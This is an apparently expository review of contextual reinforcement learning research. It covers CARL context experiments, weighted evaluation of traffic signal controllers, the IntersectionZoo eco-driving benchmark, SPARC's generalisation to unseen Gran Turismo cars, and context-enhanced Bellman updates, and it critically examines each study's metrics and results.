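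Some tasks don't need specialists because the best return is easy to work out. A cart-pole agent can't score more than the episode's step limit, so if any agent reaches that score in a context, it is the best possible reference for that context.

### Letting the agent see the context

Benjamins and colleagues next tested whether agents perform better when given the context. They compared three versions of the same agent. One received no context, one had every context feature appended to the state, and one had only the changing feature appended.

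The clearest positive example is Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with varying viscosity (the surrounding fluid's resistance to movement). Agents given the context learned faster and more steadily over five training runs, and reached higher returns. On 200 test contexts, the agent without this information failed much more often. Only the agent given viscosity and no other context feature learned the task without a large drop in test performance.

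The paper gives the experiment's training range as 1 to 2.5 times the default viscosity, but its own table lists that default as 0.00, and *CARL DMC Environments*, the library's documentation for these tasks, also lists 0. With a default of zero, the viscosity would never have changed. The experiment may have used absolute values from 1 to 2.5, or a different default, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the viscosity was always zero, the agents all trained on the same task and the context can't explain the difference between them.

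On Pendulum, with lengths from 1 to 2.2 times the default, letting the agent see the length made no meaningful difference to the average return over 20 runs. The averages were very uncertain because some runs learned almost nothing, often when the agent saw every feature. Agents that saw context did better in some test contexts, but the agent that saw none did far better in others.

Iannotta and colleagues, by contrast, found a large benefit from knowing a pendulum's length. The two studies used different training set-ups, so they may both be right. Their disagreement suggests that the value of a context feature depends on the algorithm and the training range as well as the task.

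Appending features to the state is simple, but it can make learning harder. When all of Walker's features are visible and only one varies, 13 of its 14 extra inputs are constant, and the network has to learn to ignore them. Features can also differ greatly in scale, and neural networks often learn poorly from such inputs. Ant, a four-legged robot, has a default joint stiffness of 5,000 and a friction of 0.6. CARL can rescale features, but version 0.2.0 does this only if the user asks, and even then leaves the first observation of each episode unscaled.

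Context is also difficult to use because it often acts by multiplying or dividing. In the cart-pole equation, the effect of a push is divided by the pole length, so a policy that sees a longer pole may need to change its response to every other input. The 2022 version of *Contextualize Me* proposed a network called cGate to handle this. It converts the state and the context into separate lists of numbers, then multiplies the lists entry by entry before choosing an action. The 2023 version omits cGate and leaves better ways of supplying context to future work.

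Tuning may also have affected these comparisons. In a separate experiment on Pendulum, Acrobot and LunarLander, Benjamins and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate automatically. This found good settings more often and more reliably for blind agents than for agents that saw the full context. The main experiments list one group of settings per task, used for every version of the agent, so where a context-aware agent did no better than a blind one, the settings may have suited the context-aware agent less well.

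The Mario experiment used a very different kind of context, the grid of random numbers that the level generator turns into a level. The context-aware agent received this grid as well as the game's images. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents on 16 levels and tested them on 16 others, with ten runs of each. The two kinds of agent did almost equally well in training, but the context-aware agent got further through the new levels. One possible reason is that the grid contains information about parts of the level that are not yet on screen. If so, the agent benefited from a preview of the level rather than from learning how changed physics affects an action.

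### Three shapes of training set

The last main experiment tested agents on new combinations of features. Benjamins and colleagues varied CartPole's pole length and update interval and trained C51 agents on three sets of contexts, following the scheme of Kirk and colleagues. One set filled a rectangle, another formed two narrow bands, and the last formed two lines, as in the earlier example of friction and gravity. The researchers sampled 1,000 training and 1,000 test contexts for each shape, trained each agent for 100,000 steps, and repeated the experiment with ten seeds.

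With the rectangle, both the blind and context-aware agents did fairly well within the training range and in large areas beyond it, though the context-aware agent did so over a larger area. Long update intervals combined with extreme pole lengths were hardest. Short intervals were easier for the blind agent, probably because it could correct its mistakes sooner. As with the pendulum, the map of returns doesn't show whether a low return comes from a difficult context or from poor generalisation. Some contexts with long intervals may have been impossible, particularly those with short poles, which turn faster after each push.

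The context-aware agent handled more of the long intervals than the context-blind one, and its advantage was clearest after training on the two lines, the least varied training set. Benjamins and colleagues called this counterintuitive because they expected a wider training set to produce wider generalisation. The result also fits poorly with their blog post, where they describe context-aware agents as concentrating on the training distribution and therefore being more predictable.

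The result is hard to interpret because it is unclear which context features the context-aware agent received. According to the paper, pole length and update interval varied, but the agent received pole length and *gravity*. "Gravity" may be a slip for "update interval", in which case the agent received both of the features that changed. If the description is correct, one of its two extra inputs was constant, and it received no direct information about the update interval that could explain its success with long intervals. The appendix does not settle this, so the experiment is weak evidence that giving an agent a feature's value helps it cope with changes in that feature.

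Two further experiments paired gravity with one of the other features. The results for gravity and update interval were similar but less pronounced. When gravity and pole length varied together, the blind agent did much better, and Benjamins and colleagues suspected that the two effects cancelled out. (The text presents these as variations of the CartPole experiment, but the captions name Pendulum.)

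The effects of gravity and length cancel only partly. In the cart-pole equation, doubling both leaves gravity's effect on the pole unchanged but halves the effect of a push. On Pendulum, the same change reduces the motor's effect to a quarter. The effects also cancel only when both features move in the same direction. If the two vary independently between half and double their defaults, the ratio of gravity to length ranges from a quarter to four times its default, a wider range than either feature has alone. A simpler explanation, at least for CartPole, may be Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's point that the best direction to push rarely depends on the pole's length. It would often not depend on gravity either.

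Researchers could test for cancellation by comparing how the blind agent performs when contexts share the same ratio of gravity to length and when the ratio differs. If the agent did well only when the ratio was the same, cancellation would be the better explanation. Researchers can choose these contexts in CARL because it exposes both gravity and length.

Neither the blind nor the context-aware agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values, and both were even less reliable outside the training distribution. The context-aware agent sees the values in a new combination but has had no practice with it. These tests also vary greatly in difficulty because the paper defines interpolation loosely. For example, a default pole with an update interval of 0.2 seconds would count as interpolation if the pole length was within its training range, even though no agent can keep that pole up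 beyond the second step.

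## Contexts taken from real streets: traffic signals and IntersectionZoo

Researchers who use CARL choose which pole lengths to test, but a city's streets determine which junctions a traffic signal controller must handle. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often ignore this and judge a method on a few chosen instances, a problem they call *task underspecification*. "Traffic signal control" covers hundreds of problems with different lanes, turns and traffic flows, and a published score may come from only one of them.

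A first experiment compared algorithms on five versions of each of three control tasks, and their relative performance depended on the version. One task was to fly a simulated quadcopter through an obstacle course. PPO and its predecessor TRPO did equally well on one course, but PPO scored about 0.75 higher on another, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal.

To score a method on a whole task, Jayawardana and colleagues weight each instance by its importance:

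E = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the method's normalised score on instance i, and pᵢ is the importance of that instance. The weights add up to 1. They might reflect how common a type of junction is, or how much a city cares about it.

Which method wins can depend on how the contexts are weighted. Suppose lower delay scores are better, and controller A scores 0.7 at quiet junctions and 1.6 at busy ones, while controller B scores 0.9 at both. A wins with an average of 0.79 in a city where 90% of junctions are quiet, but loses with an average of 1.15 where only half are.

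Each score sᵢ comes from a separate model, trained and tested on instance i alone. The formula therefore measures how reliably a learning algorithm works across a task. It doesn't measure how well one trained policy performs in unseen contexts, so there is no generalisation gap to report.

### Signals at 164 intersections

Jayawardana and colleagues applied the formula to six signal controllers from RESCO, an existing traffic benchmark. Four use reinforcement learning: IDQN, IPPO, MPLight, and MPLight\*, which adds sensor information. The two conventional controllers are "fixed time", which repeats a tuned cycle of green phases, and "max pressure", which gives green to the movements with the greatest build-up of traffic.

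The instances came from Salt Lake City, and each was weighted by its frequency in the area. The main text gives 164 unique intersections and the appendix gives 345, possibly because many of the 345 share a configuration. The exact results are in *Tackling the Long Tail of Transportation Optimization with Machine Learning* (Wu, 2026), a keynote by one of the study's researchers. A score of 1 means the same delay as under an untuned fixed-time controller.

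| Controller | Type | Relative delay (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, tuned | conventional | 0.82 |
| Max pressure | conventional | 0.98 |
| IDQN | learned | 1.06 |
| MPLight | learned | 1.11 |
| MPLight\* | learned | 1.49 |
| IPPO | learned | 1.69 |

Both conventional controllers beat all four learned controllers, and the learned ones did worse than even the untuned cycle. IPPO did well on the usual benchmark junction, scoring 0.84 (lower is better), but came last across the city at about 1.7.

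That junction is in Ingolstadt, Germany. The change from 0.84 to 1.7 therefore reflects both the move from one instance to many and the move from a German junction to American ones. Tuning may also have favoured the fixed-time controller. Jayawardana and colleagues fine-tuned it, which they note is easy even on an ordinary computer, but they describe no similar tuning of the learned methods for each intersection. They warn against reading the result as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals. In a keynote, Wu interprets it more broadly, as a sign that deep reinforcement learning is not robust to variations in a task.

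The street data also have problems. Jayawardana and colleagues filled in missing values with averages, such as a default speed of 25 mph. Their summary reports a mean inflow of 73.5 vehicles per hour with a standard deviation of 774, which implies either a few extremely busy roads or an error.

### The same test on control tasks

Jayawardana and colleagues then used CARL to build variants of three familiar tasks, one for each combination of feature values. CartPole had four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three push strengths and three levels of gravity, for a total of 576 instances. Pendulum had 180 and HalfCheetah 120. Every instance had equal weight.

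On the standard CartPole, all four algorithms tested got a perfect score. Across the family of CartPole instances, PPO did best, followed by TRPO, DQN (which estimates the value of each action) and ARS (which searches for policy parameters at random). PPO solved 61% of the instances optimally and TRPO 56%. On Pendulum, TRPO was best in the standard version, but SAC was best across the family. On HalfCheetah, the only change in ranking was that the third- and fourth-place algorithms swapped places.

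All four algorithms struggled on nearly 17% of the CartPole instances, and some of those are probably impossible. With a push of 1 newton, a 10-kilogram cart and normal gravity, the cart-pole equation implies that the push can overcome gravity only while the pole leans less than about 0.6 degrees. Episodes can start with a lean of nearly 3 degrees, so in most of them no policy can keep the pole up. The same is true of all 64 instances that combine the weakest push with one of the two heaviest carts and normal or double gravity. Jayawardana and colleagues checked that the instances in their first experiment were solvable, but report no such check for these families.

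The grid also gives a cart of 0.1 kilograms the same weight as one of 10, which doesn't reflect any user's request. When Jayawardana and colleagues replaced the equal weights with five random sets, PPO ranked first under one set and last under another. Random weights of similar size would mostly average out over 576 instances, so at least some of these sets probably put most of their weight on a small part of the family. The experiment shows that weights can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show how often realistic weights would do so.

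A suite of several tasks has the same weakness if it uses only one instance of each. Jayawardana and colleagues ranked four algorithms on every combination of one Pendulum, one HalfCheetah and one MountainCar instance. SAC, which ranks first on the standard instances, came first in only 43% of the combinations, followed by TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%.

### Estimating the score from fewer instances

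Training a separate model for every instance takes a lot of compute, so Jayawardana and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the full score from a subset. In the first, they drew instances at random with replacement, in proportion to their weights. In the second, they drew instances without replacement and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. In the third, they grouped similar instances using k-means clustering, trained on one real instance near the centre of each group, and gave that instance the whole group's weight.

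Clustering was generally the most accurate method for traffic signals, but it needed about half of the instances to give reasonable estimates, which for 164 intersections still means training 82 models per method. Clustering also assumes that intersections with similar features produce similar scores, and it becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. For families with many features, Jayawardana and colleagues recommend sampling with replacement, which gives estimates that are correct on average but vary a lot.

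Sampling without replacement did well when all instances had equal weight and badly when they didn't, probably because it counts the weights twice, once in the draw and again in the average. Suppose a city has 100 common types of junction with a weight of 0.009 each and 100 rare types with a weight of 0.001 each, so the rare types hold 10% of the total. A draw of ten in proportion to weight will typically contain nine common types and one rare one. When the ten weights are rescaled to sum to one, the rare type counts for 0.001 / 0.082, or about 1%. If the method being tested fails mainly at rare junctions, the estimate will be far too favourable. Jayawardana and colleagues saw this pattern when they gave low weights to the intersections with long waits, and the opposite error when they gave those intersections high weights.

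### One policy for a whole city

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for *eco-driving*, which means driving in a way that lowers emissions, for example by slowing down early for a red light instead of idling at it. Training a new model for each intersection may suit a traffic light, but a car drives through many intersections, so the benchmark requires the same policy to work at all of them.

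Each simulation contains one intersection with traffic lights, plus its neighbours, so that vehicles arrive in realistic bunches. The learned policy sets the acceleration of some vehicles, and a standard rule decides when they change lanes. The other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for human driving that the designers fitted to drone recordings of real traffic. The reward increases with speed and decreases with carbon dioxide emissions and stopping. Without the penalty for stopping, a vehicle could lower emissions by stopping at the start of the road and blocking the vehicles behind it.

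IntersectionZoo covers 16,334 intersections in ten US cities, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. Lane layouts and speed limits come from OpenStreetMap, gradients from the US Geological Survey, and traffic levels from official annual counts. The signal timings, however, come from a search for the best fixed plan at each intersection, not from the plan in use.

Vehicles can observe context features such as the signal timing, temperature, humidity, number of lanes, lane length, speed limit, and the share of vehicles the policy controls. Other features, such as how aggressively the human drivers behave, are hidden. The designers chose the visible features partly based on what a real car could find out. Every policy in the paper's experiments received the observable context, so the results don't show whether it helped.

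IntersectionZoo's advertised total of about a million scenarios comes from combining each of 16,334 intersections with four seasons, five levels of adoption, two times of day, and electric or combustion engines. That makes 80 versions of each intersection, or 1.3 million scenarios. (The paper gives the number of adoption levels as four but lists five.) Because only the intersections are different places, a random split of scenarios could put the same intersection in the training set in winter and the test set in summer. To test on new streets, researchers have to split by intersection.

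### What counts as an improvement

A policy could lower emissions by letting fewer vehicles through, so the benchmark also checks *throughput*, the number of vehicles that cross. It scores each approach, meaning each road that leads into an intersection. The *effective emission benefit* is

E = 100 × Σₐ (hₐ − eₐ) / Σₐ hₐ,

where hₐ is the average emission per vehicle on approach a with human-like driving, and eₐ is the same average under the policy. If the policy raises emissions or lowers throughput on an approach, eₐ is replaced by hₐ, which gives a benefit of zero there.

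This score can never be negative, so a policy that makes every approach worse gets 0%, the same as one that changes nothing. The rule makes sense if cars would switch back to human-like driving wherever the policy fails, but someone would first have to identify those approaches. The simulations also didn't test what happens when the policy controls cars on one approach while cars on the next have switched back.

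Chance alone can produce a positive score. Suppose a policy drives exactly like the human model, and measured emissions on each approach vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%. If the benchmark keeps only the gains, the average is +0.8%. If throughput also falls by chance on half of the approaches, independently of emissions, the average drops to +0.4%. Researchers can shrink this error by averaging more episodes per approach, or remove it by using one set of simulations to choose where the policy applies and another to score it. The paper doesn't report the number of episodes averaged.

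The formula also gives every approach equal weight, regardless of how much traffic it carries. For example, two approaches might have the same emissions per vehicle, but one carries 900 vehicles and the other 100. A policy that cuts emissions by 10% on the quieter approach and not at all on the busier one would score 5%, although total emissions would fall by only 1%. Weighting each approach by its traffic, along the lines of the 2022 formula, would correct this.

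### Results within a city

The designers tested five learning algorithms in Salt Lake City and Atlanta, in summer weather, with the policy controlling a third of vehicles. DDPG learns a continuous action, here the acceleration, from an estimate of future reward. MAPPO and MADDPG are versions of PPO and DDPG whose reward estimates use information from all controlled vehicles during training, and GCRL uses a network designed to model cooperation between vehicles. GLOSA is a hand-written rule, already used by carmakers, that lets a car glide towards a red light.

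| Method | Benefit in Atlanta (621 intersections) | Benefit in Salt Lake City (282 intersections) |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 4.47% | 0% |
| DDPG | 2.84% | 2.95% |
| GLOSA (hand-written rule) | 2.30% | 0.95% |
| MAPPO | 1.11% | 0.61% |
| PPO | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| GCRL | 0% | 0% |

Only DDPG beat the hand-written rule in both cities. MADDPG had the best score in Atlanta but no benefit in Salt Lake City, so a benchmark with only one city would have given a very different impression of it.

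The *IntersectionZoo* preprint (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) did not include GLOSA, MADDPG or an overall score, and it concluded that all four of its algorithms "fail to generalize". The published version concludes more mildly that most algorithms achieve positive benefits overall. This is weak evidence of success because the score cannot fall below zero.

The histograms of individual approaches are also hard to interpret. Both versions explain the tall bar at 0% partly by the rule that sets the benefit to zero when throughput falls. The bar can therefore include both approaches where nothing changed and approaches where the policy caused a traffic jam. Separate counts for lower throughput, higher emissions and no change would show how each algorithm fails.

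These results may not measure generalisation even within a city. The benchmark allows researchers to hold out some of a city's scenarios, but for this experiment the paper says only that training and testing used the same city, and it doesn't give the size of a held-out set. If the same intersections appeared in both phases, the table shows how well one policy can learn many contexts, as with CARL's general agent on 64 pole lengths.

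The algorithms used a software library's default settings and trained for 5,000 episodes, about eight per intersection in Atlanta. The designers say more training would not have helped. They trained each algorithm with four seeds and selected the best policy at evaluation, so the table doesn't show a typical run or the spread between runs.

The score compares each policy with human-like driving, not with the best achievable result, so it also doesn't measure how much better a policy could do. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by much the same group, provides a rough guide. It estimates that eco-driving could cut emissions at intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco by 11–22% if every vehicle took part. With a tenth of vehicles taking part, the estimated benefit is a quarter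 to a half of that, or roughly 3–11%. The best Atlanta result in IntersectionZoo is 4.47% with a third of vehicles. The two studies measure benefits differently, but the comparison suggests that the tested algorithms left a good deal of room for improvement.

### New combinations of familiar values

IntersectionZoo can also generate artificial intersections from ranges that the researcher sets. The IntersectionZoo paper uses them to test whether PPO and DDPG can handle new combinations of familiar values, an ability known as systematicity. Both algorithms trained on intersections from the wide ranges below, except those whose features all fell within the narrow ranges. The excluded intersections formed the test set.

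| Feature | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes and signal phases | six combinations | two of the six |
| Vehicles per hour | 100–600 | 400–500 |
| Green phase (seconds) | 20–32 | 26–29 |
| Red phase (seconds) | 20–32 | 26–29 |
| Lane length (metres) | 100–775 | 325–500 |
| Speed limit (metres per second) | 16–20 | 17–18 |
| Signal offset (seconds) | 1–3 | 2–3 |

Both algorithms did worse than human-like driving in most cases. The designers conclude that the algorithms fail to generalise systematically, but the test hardly requires them to, because removing the excluded block changed almost nothing about training. If each feature varies uniformly and independently, the block is 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 7/27 × 1/4 × 1/2 of the training space, or about one part in 7,400. Even if nothing had been excluded, 5,000 training episodes would have contained fewer than one such intersection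 on average.

The policies also trained on contexts very similar to the test contexts. An intersection with 399 vehicles per hour could appear in training even if every other feature was in its test range. In the friction and gravity example, by contrast, the agent never encountered low friction and low gravity together. The poor results here more likely mean that the policies had not learned to drive well at generated intersections in general. Scores on new intersections from the training ranges would have shown whether this was the case, but the paper doesn't report any. The designers could test recombination better by excluding a whole pairing from training, such as heavy traffic on short lanes, whatever the values of the other features.

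### From Salt Lake City to Atlanta

In the last experiment, the designers trained PPO and DDPG in Salt Lake City and tested them in Atlanta without further training. Both did poorly. The paper reports these results only as a histogram, so there is no transfer score to compare with the 2.84% that DDPG reached when it trained in Atlanta.

IntersectionZoo presents this as a test of productivity, or generalisation beyond the training data. However, two cities can have different distributions and still share many kinds of street. An Atlanta intersection may have a lane length, speed limit and traffic flow that are all common in Salt Lake City. The test is out-of-distribution, but it requires extrapolation only at intersections outside Salt Lake City's ranges, and the paper doesn't report how many there are.

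A policy can score lower in a new city just because the mix of streets is different. Suppose a policy cuts emissions by 4% on long approaches and has no effect on short ones, and that all approaches start with the same emissions. If 75% of approaches are long in the training city and 25% in the test city, the benefit falls from 3% to 1%, even though the policy does as well as before on each kind of approach. Researchers can check for this by reweighting the training city's results to match the test city's mix of streets. If the test result is still lower than the reweighted one, the remaining gap must have another cause, such as unfamiliar feature values or features that the weights left out.

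Even then, the remaining drop has no single explanation, because lanes, traffic, gradients, signal timings and climate may all differ between cities. CausalWorld's approach of changing one variable at a time would work here too. For example, researchers could give a Salt Lake City intersection Atlanta's traffic flow and keep everything else the same. IntersectionZoo's adjustable scenarios allow this, but its published experiments don't include such a test.

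### Street data or chosen ranges

The designers prefer real data partly because hand-set ranges can accidentally change a task's difficulty. Eco-driving is hard on short lanes, so every method would score poorly on a benchmark with too many of them. In the larger eco-driving study, Jayawardana and colleagues add that real data can also mislead when it comes from one place or combines features of different places. Manhattan's grid is popular with traffic researchers, but few other cities have a similar layout, and adding American traffic flows to German junctions would create intersections that exist nowhere.

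A real distribution of contexts is the right choice for predicting how a policy would perform in a particular city, but it is less useful for finding out why the policy fails. Features of real streets tend to vary together (busy roads usually have more lanes, for example), and unusual combinations are too rare to test properly. Hand-set ranges can separate the features and cover the rare cases, but the resulting average doesn't describe any actual place. IntersectionZoo supports both approaches, and even its city scenarios combine them, with streets taken from data and the share of vehicles that follow the policy chosen by the researcher.

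That choice affects which intersections matter. In the larger study, about 20% of intersections provided nearly 70% of the benefit, but these were mostly different intersections at different levels of adoption. Importance weights that suit a city with few eco-driving cars would therefore be wrong once most cars are eco-driving.

Other work by the group trains several policies instead of relying on one. In a conference abstract on eco-driving, Jayawardana (2024) sorts similar scenarios into 28 groups, trains a separate policy for each group, and tests how well each policy transfers to the others. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with one policy trained across all contexts and makes several specialised copies. It allocates more of a fixed training budget to the copies predicted to bring additional contexts up to an acceptable score. The paper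 argues that a single policy has limited capacity and that training on dissimilar contexts can make it worse at each of them. IntersectionZoo's results are compatible with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the benchmark paper includes no specialists trained on individual intersections.

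## Using context labels during training: unseen racing cars and few training contexts

IntersectionZoo's policies received the observable context during both training and testing. Simulator labels can also help agents that won't have them later. A method can use the true context only in training, as the correct answer for a network that learns to estimate it from recent experience. Or it can treat context features as coordinates and calculate how a recorded step would have turned out if, for example, gravity had been slightly stronger.

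### Labels as a teaching signal

The training-only approach comes from robotics. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk, using only simulation. The friction, payload and motor strength are available in the simulator but not on a real robot, so they split training into two phases. In the first, an encoder compressed 17 true values from the simulator into eight numbers, which the policy received along with the robot's state. In the second, another network learned to predict those eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, about half a second of movement. This network replaced the encoder on the real robot.

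Predicting the eight numbers is easier than recovering all 17 values. A heavier load and weaker motors, for example, might slow a leg in much the same way, so the robot can't tell them apart from its recent movement, but it doesn't need to if both require the same correction. This may also explain why one of Iannotta and colleagues' estimators, trained to reproduce the simulator's true parameters, barely improved on a blind agent when pushing boxes. The real robot never failed in trials on sand, mud and tall grass, and it got down a flight of trail stairs in 70% of attempts without having seen stairs in training.

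Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, merged the two phases and applied the method to racing. SPARC trains two policies at once. The expert receives the current observation and the true context c, which an encoder ψ turns into 64 numbers. The adapter receives the observation and a history h of the last 50 observations and actions, which a network φ turns into another 64. The expert learns by reinforcement learning, while φ learns by reducing the squared difference

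‖φ(h) − ψ(c)‖².

The adapter copies the rest of its network from the expert and drives the car throughout training, so φ learns from situations its own mistakes lead to. Testing requires only the adapter, which never receives the true context.

### Which cars count as unfamiliar

Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing game with detailed physics, has about 500 cars. Researchers can't divide them into training and test sets as simply as they divide values of gravity, because cars differ in many features, such as mass, length, width, weight distribution, power source and driven wheels. Grooten and colleagues ranked the cars by how unusual they were, using an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a data set at random values of random features. Unusual items usually take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical ones do. They trained on the 400 or so most typical cars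 and tested on the 100 or so most unusual, which included a racing kart, a heavy pickup truck and the Dodge Tomahawk, an extremely fast car that is notoriously hard to control.

This split tests cars at the edges of the distribution, whereas a random split would have produced an in-distribution test. However, it doesn't separate the ways a car can be unusual. The kart is probably lighter than any training car, which would make it a case of extrapolation, while another car might combine familiar values in a rare way. The ranking also depends on a car's specifications, which may be a poor guide to how it handles.

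Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by the time of the game's scripted driver in the same car, because unusual cars can be hard for any driver and slow cars would dominate an average of raw lap times. A ratio below 1 means a lap faster than the scripted driver's. A car that never finishes a lap gets a ratio of 2.

The experiment compared SPARC with RMA and three other agents. One saw only the current observation, and another also saw the history but trained without context labels. The third, called the "Oracle", saw the true context during both training and testing, but no history. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars that finished a lap, with the average lap-time ratio in brackets, over three training runs.

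| Agent | Extra input in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | none | 95.2% (1.06) | 81.9% (1.17) | 100% (0.96) |
| History, no labels | history | 92.6% (1.08) | 86.7% (1.12) | 99.3% (0.96) |
| RMA | history | 97.1% (1.06) | 78.0% (1.30) | 100% (0.97) |
| SPARC | history | 98.1% (1.05) | 89.0% (1.12) | 100% (0.96) |
| Oracle | true context | 90.9% (1.13) | 89.6% (1.12) | 85.3% (1.14) |

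SPARC does better because it finishes more laps, not because it is faster. Excluding the 2s assigned to unfinished laps, its average ratio on Grand Valley is about 1.03, compared with 1.01 for the history agent without labels and 1.02 for the agent with only the observation. On the Nürburgring, SPARC averages 1.01 and the other two each average 0.99. SPARC may look slower partly because its average includes laps in difficult cars that the others could not finish in.

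The history agent is the most informative comparison because it has the same inputs as SPARC in the test and differs mainly in having trained without labels. SPARC finished in a larger share of the cars on all three tracks, by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points. With three runs each, only the Grand Valley difference is large compared with the uncertainty.

### The Oracle's poor results

The Oracle had the best lap-time ratio on every track with the cars used for training, but it came last on two of the three tracks with unseen cars. Knowing the true context therefore does not guarantee the best result, and the name "Oracle" is misleading if it suggests an upper limit on performance.

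Grooten and colleagues suggest that lacking a history hurt the Oracle's performance, since history can reveal things that the context and the current observation leave out. The label itself may also have been a cause, because the Oracle's network had never received a mass as low as the kart's, so nothing in training determined how it would respond to one. SPARC avoids this problem because it never receives the label in the test, although the kart's movements may be unfamiliar too. An agent with both the true context and the history would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

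A simpler experiment used one racing car with adjustable engine power and mass. Both varied between 75% and 125% of their defaults in training and between 50% and 150% in the test. The test included 320 combinations outside the training range, or 960 tests over three runs. The reported percentages imply that SPARC failed to finish in one of these tests, the Oracle in seven, RMA in eight, the observation-only agent in 12 and the history agent in 16. Light cars with powerful engines were the hardest. Inside the training range, SPARC, RMA and the Oracle were equally fast, so testing only there would not have distinguished them.

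Grooten and colleagues also tested simulated robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. SPARC had the highest average return on two of the three robots, but the Oracle did best on the one-legged Hopper.

In March 2025, an update to Gran Turismo changed the physics of every car, which allowed an unplanned test of agents trained on the old version. In the updated game, these agents drove the unseen cars on Grand Valley. The share of cars that finished fell from 94% to 73% for the history agent and from 95% to 82% for RMA, but only from 98% to 97% for SPARC. Grooten and colleagues credit SPARC's ability to adapt without a full description of the context.

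The Oracle had labels describing the car but not the new physics, and no history from which to infer the change. Its share still fell only from 93% to 91%, and on familiar cars it slowed down less than SPARC did. Inferring the new physics therefore can't be the only way to cope with the update. The percentages are also consistent with a single training run per agent, and the paper gives no margins of error.

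SPARC mainly requires a simulator that reports the true context and covers enough variety. The real system needs no context labels, but the features that matter there must affect the agent's recent experience in ways that φ learned to recognise. These effects must also appear early enough for the agent to respond, since a 50-step history doesn't help if the car has already left the track at the first corner.

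### Labels as coordinates

SPARC trained on about 400 cars. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) start from a single training context and calculate what would happen in nearby ones.

Their method builds on the Bellman equation, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to estimate future reward. Let Q(s, a, c) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and context c, then following the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

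Q(s, a, c) = E[r + γ Q(s′, a′, c)],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. To use this equation in a new context, an algorithm needs to know r and s′ there. The *context-enhanced Bellman equation* replaces them with estimates based on the training context c₀. If the simulator is deterministic, with next state f(s, a, c) and reward R(s, a, s′, c), the estimates are

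s̃′ = f + (∂f/∂c)(c − c₀)

r̃ = R + (∂R/∂c + ∂R/∂s′ · ∂f/∂c)(c − c₀),

with every term on the right calculated at c₀. The new equation is then

Q̃(s, a, c) = E[r̃ + γ Q̃(s̃′, a′, c)].

The derivatives measure how quickly the next state and reward change as the context changes. The reward has two such terms because the context can alter it directly, as when a target moves, or indirectly, by altering the next state.

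In a one-dimensional example simplified from one in the paper, an agent pushes an object at position x with force F, and the object moves to x + 0.1bF. The context b is how strongly the object responds to the push. The reward is minus the squared distance between the object's new position and a target at 2. In the training context b = 1, an object at x = 1 pushed with F = 2 moves to 1.2, and the reward is −0.64. The new position changes by 0.2 per unit of b, and the reward changes by 1.6 per unit of position, so the estimated reward rises by 0.32 per unit of b.

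| Context b | Next position | Estimated reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.22 | −0.608 | −0.6084 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.32 | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 1.00 |

The estimated position is exact here because position depends linearly on b, but the reward is nonlinear in b. Moving ten times as far from the training context makes the reward error 100 times larger. At b = 6, the object has overshot the target, and the estimated reward is positive even though rewards in this task cannot be positive.

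Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and smooth dynamics and rewards, the error in Q also grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀. They confirmed this rate in a small grid world where the context was the probability of slipping. However, the proof requires a discount factor below a limit that depends on how sharply the next state and the policy respond to changes. In many physical simulators, a small change in the current state carries over almost fully to the next, so the discount factor of 0.99 used in most of the paper's experiments would meet this requirement only if the policy hardly reacted to the state.

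The practical version is called *context sample enhancement*. The agent trains in the original context and stores each step. Before learning from a stored step, the algorithm picks a context 0.1 away from c₀, adjusts the next state and reward with the formulas above, and relabels the step with the new context. This produces varied data without running the simulator in any new context.

### Where the approximation falls short

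Chapman and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in the single context and with *local domain randomisation*, which runs the true simulator in contexts 0.1 away. The randomised agents trained on exact data, so comparing against them shows roughly how much performance the approximation loses. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target position, both methods consistently beat ordinary training. With a two-legged robot rewarded for running at a given speed, both methods performed almost as well at target speeds from 0 to 2 as at the training speed of 2.

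Both methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training in contexts farther from the training context. This happened with pendulum masses above about 1.6 (the training value was 1), with target speeds above 2.6, and with changed gravity in a version of cart-pole. Agents may learn little about these contexts from ones within 0.1 of the training value. This is a more likely cause than the linear approximation, because local randomisation doesn't use one and failed in the same places.

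Another result is evidence against blaming the approximation. When a four-legged robot had to walk in a given direction, the new method did worse than local randomisation for some directions. The context here is the desired direction. It doesn't affect the dynamics, and it enters the reward only as a linear term, multiplied by the robot's velocity, so the calculated data should have been exact. Local randomisation also did better on cart-pole with varied pole lengths. The approximation is a more plausible cause there, because the length appears in a denominator.

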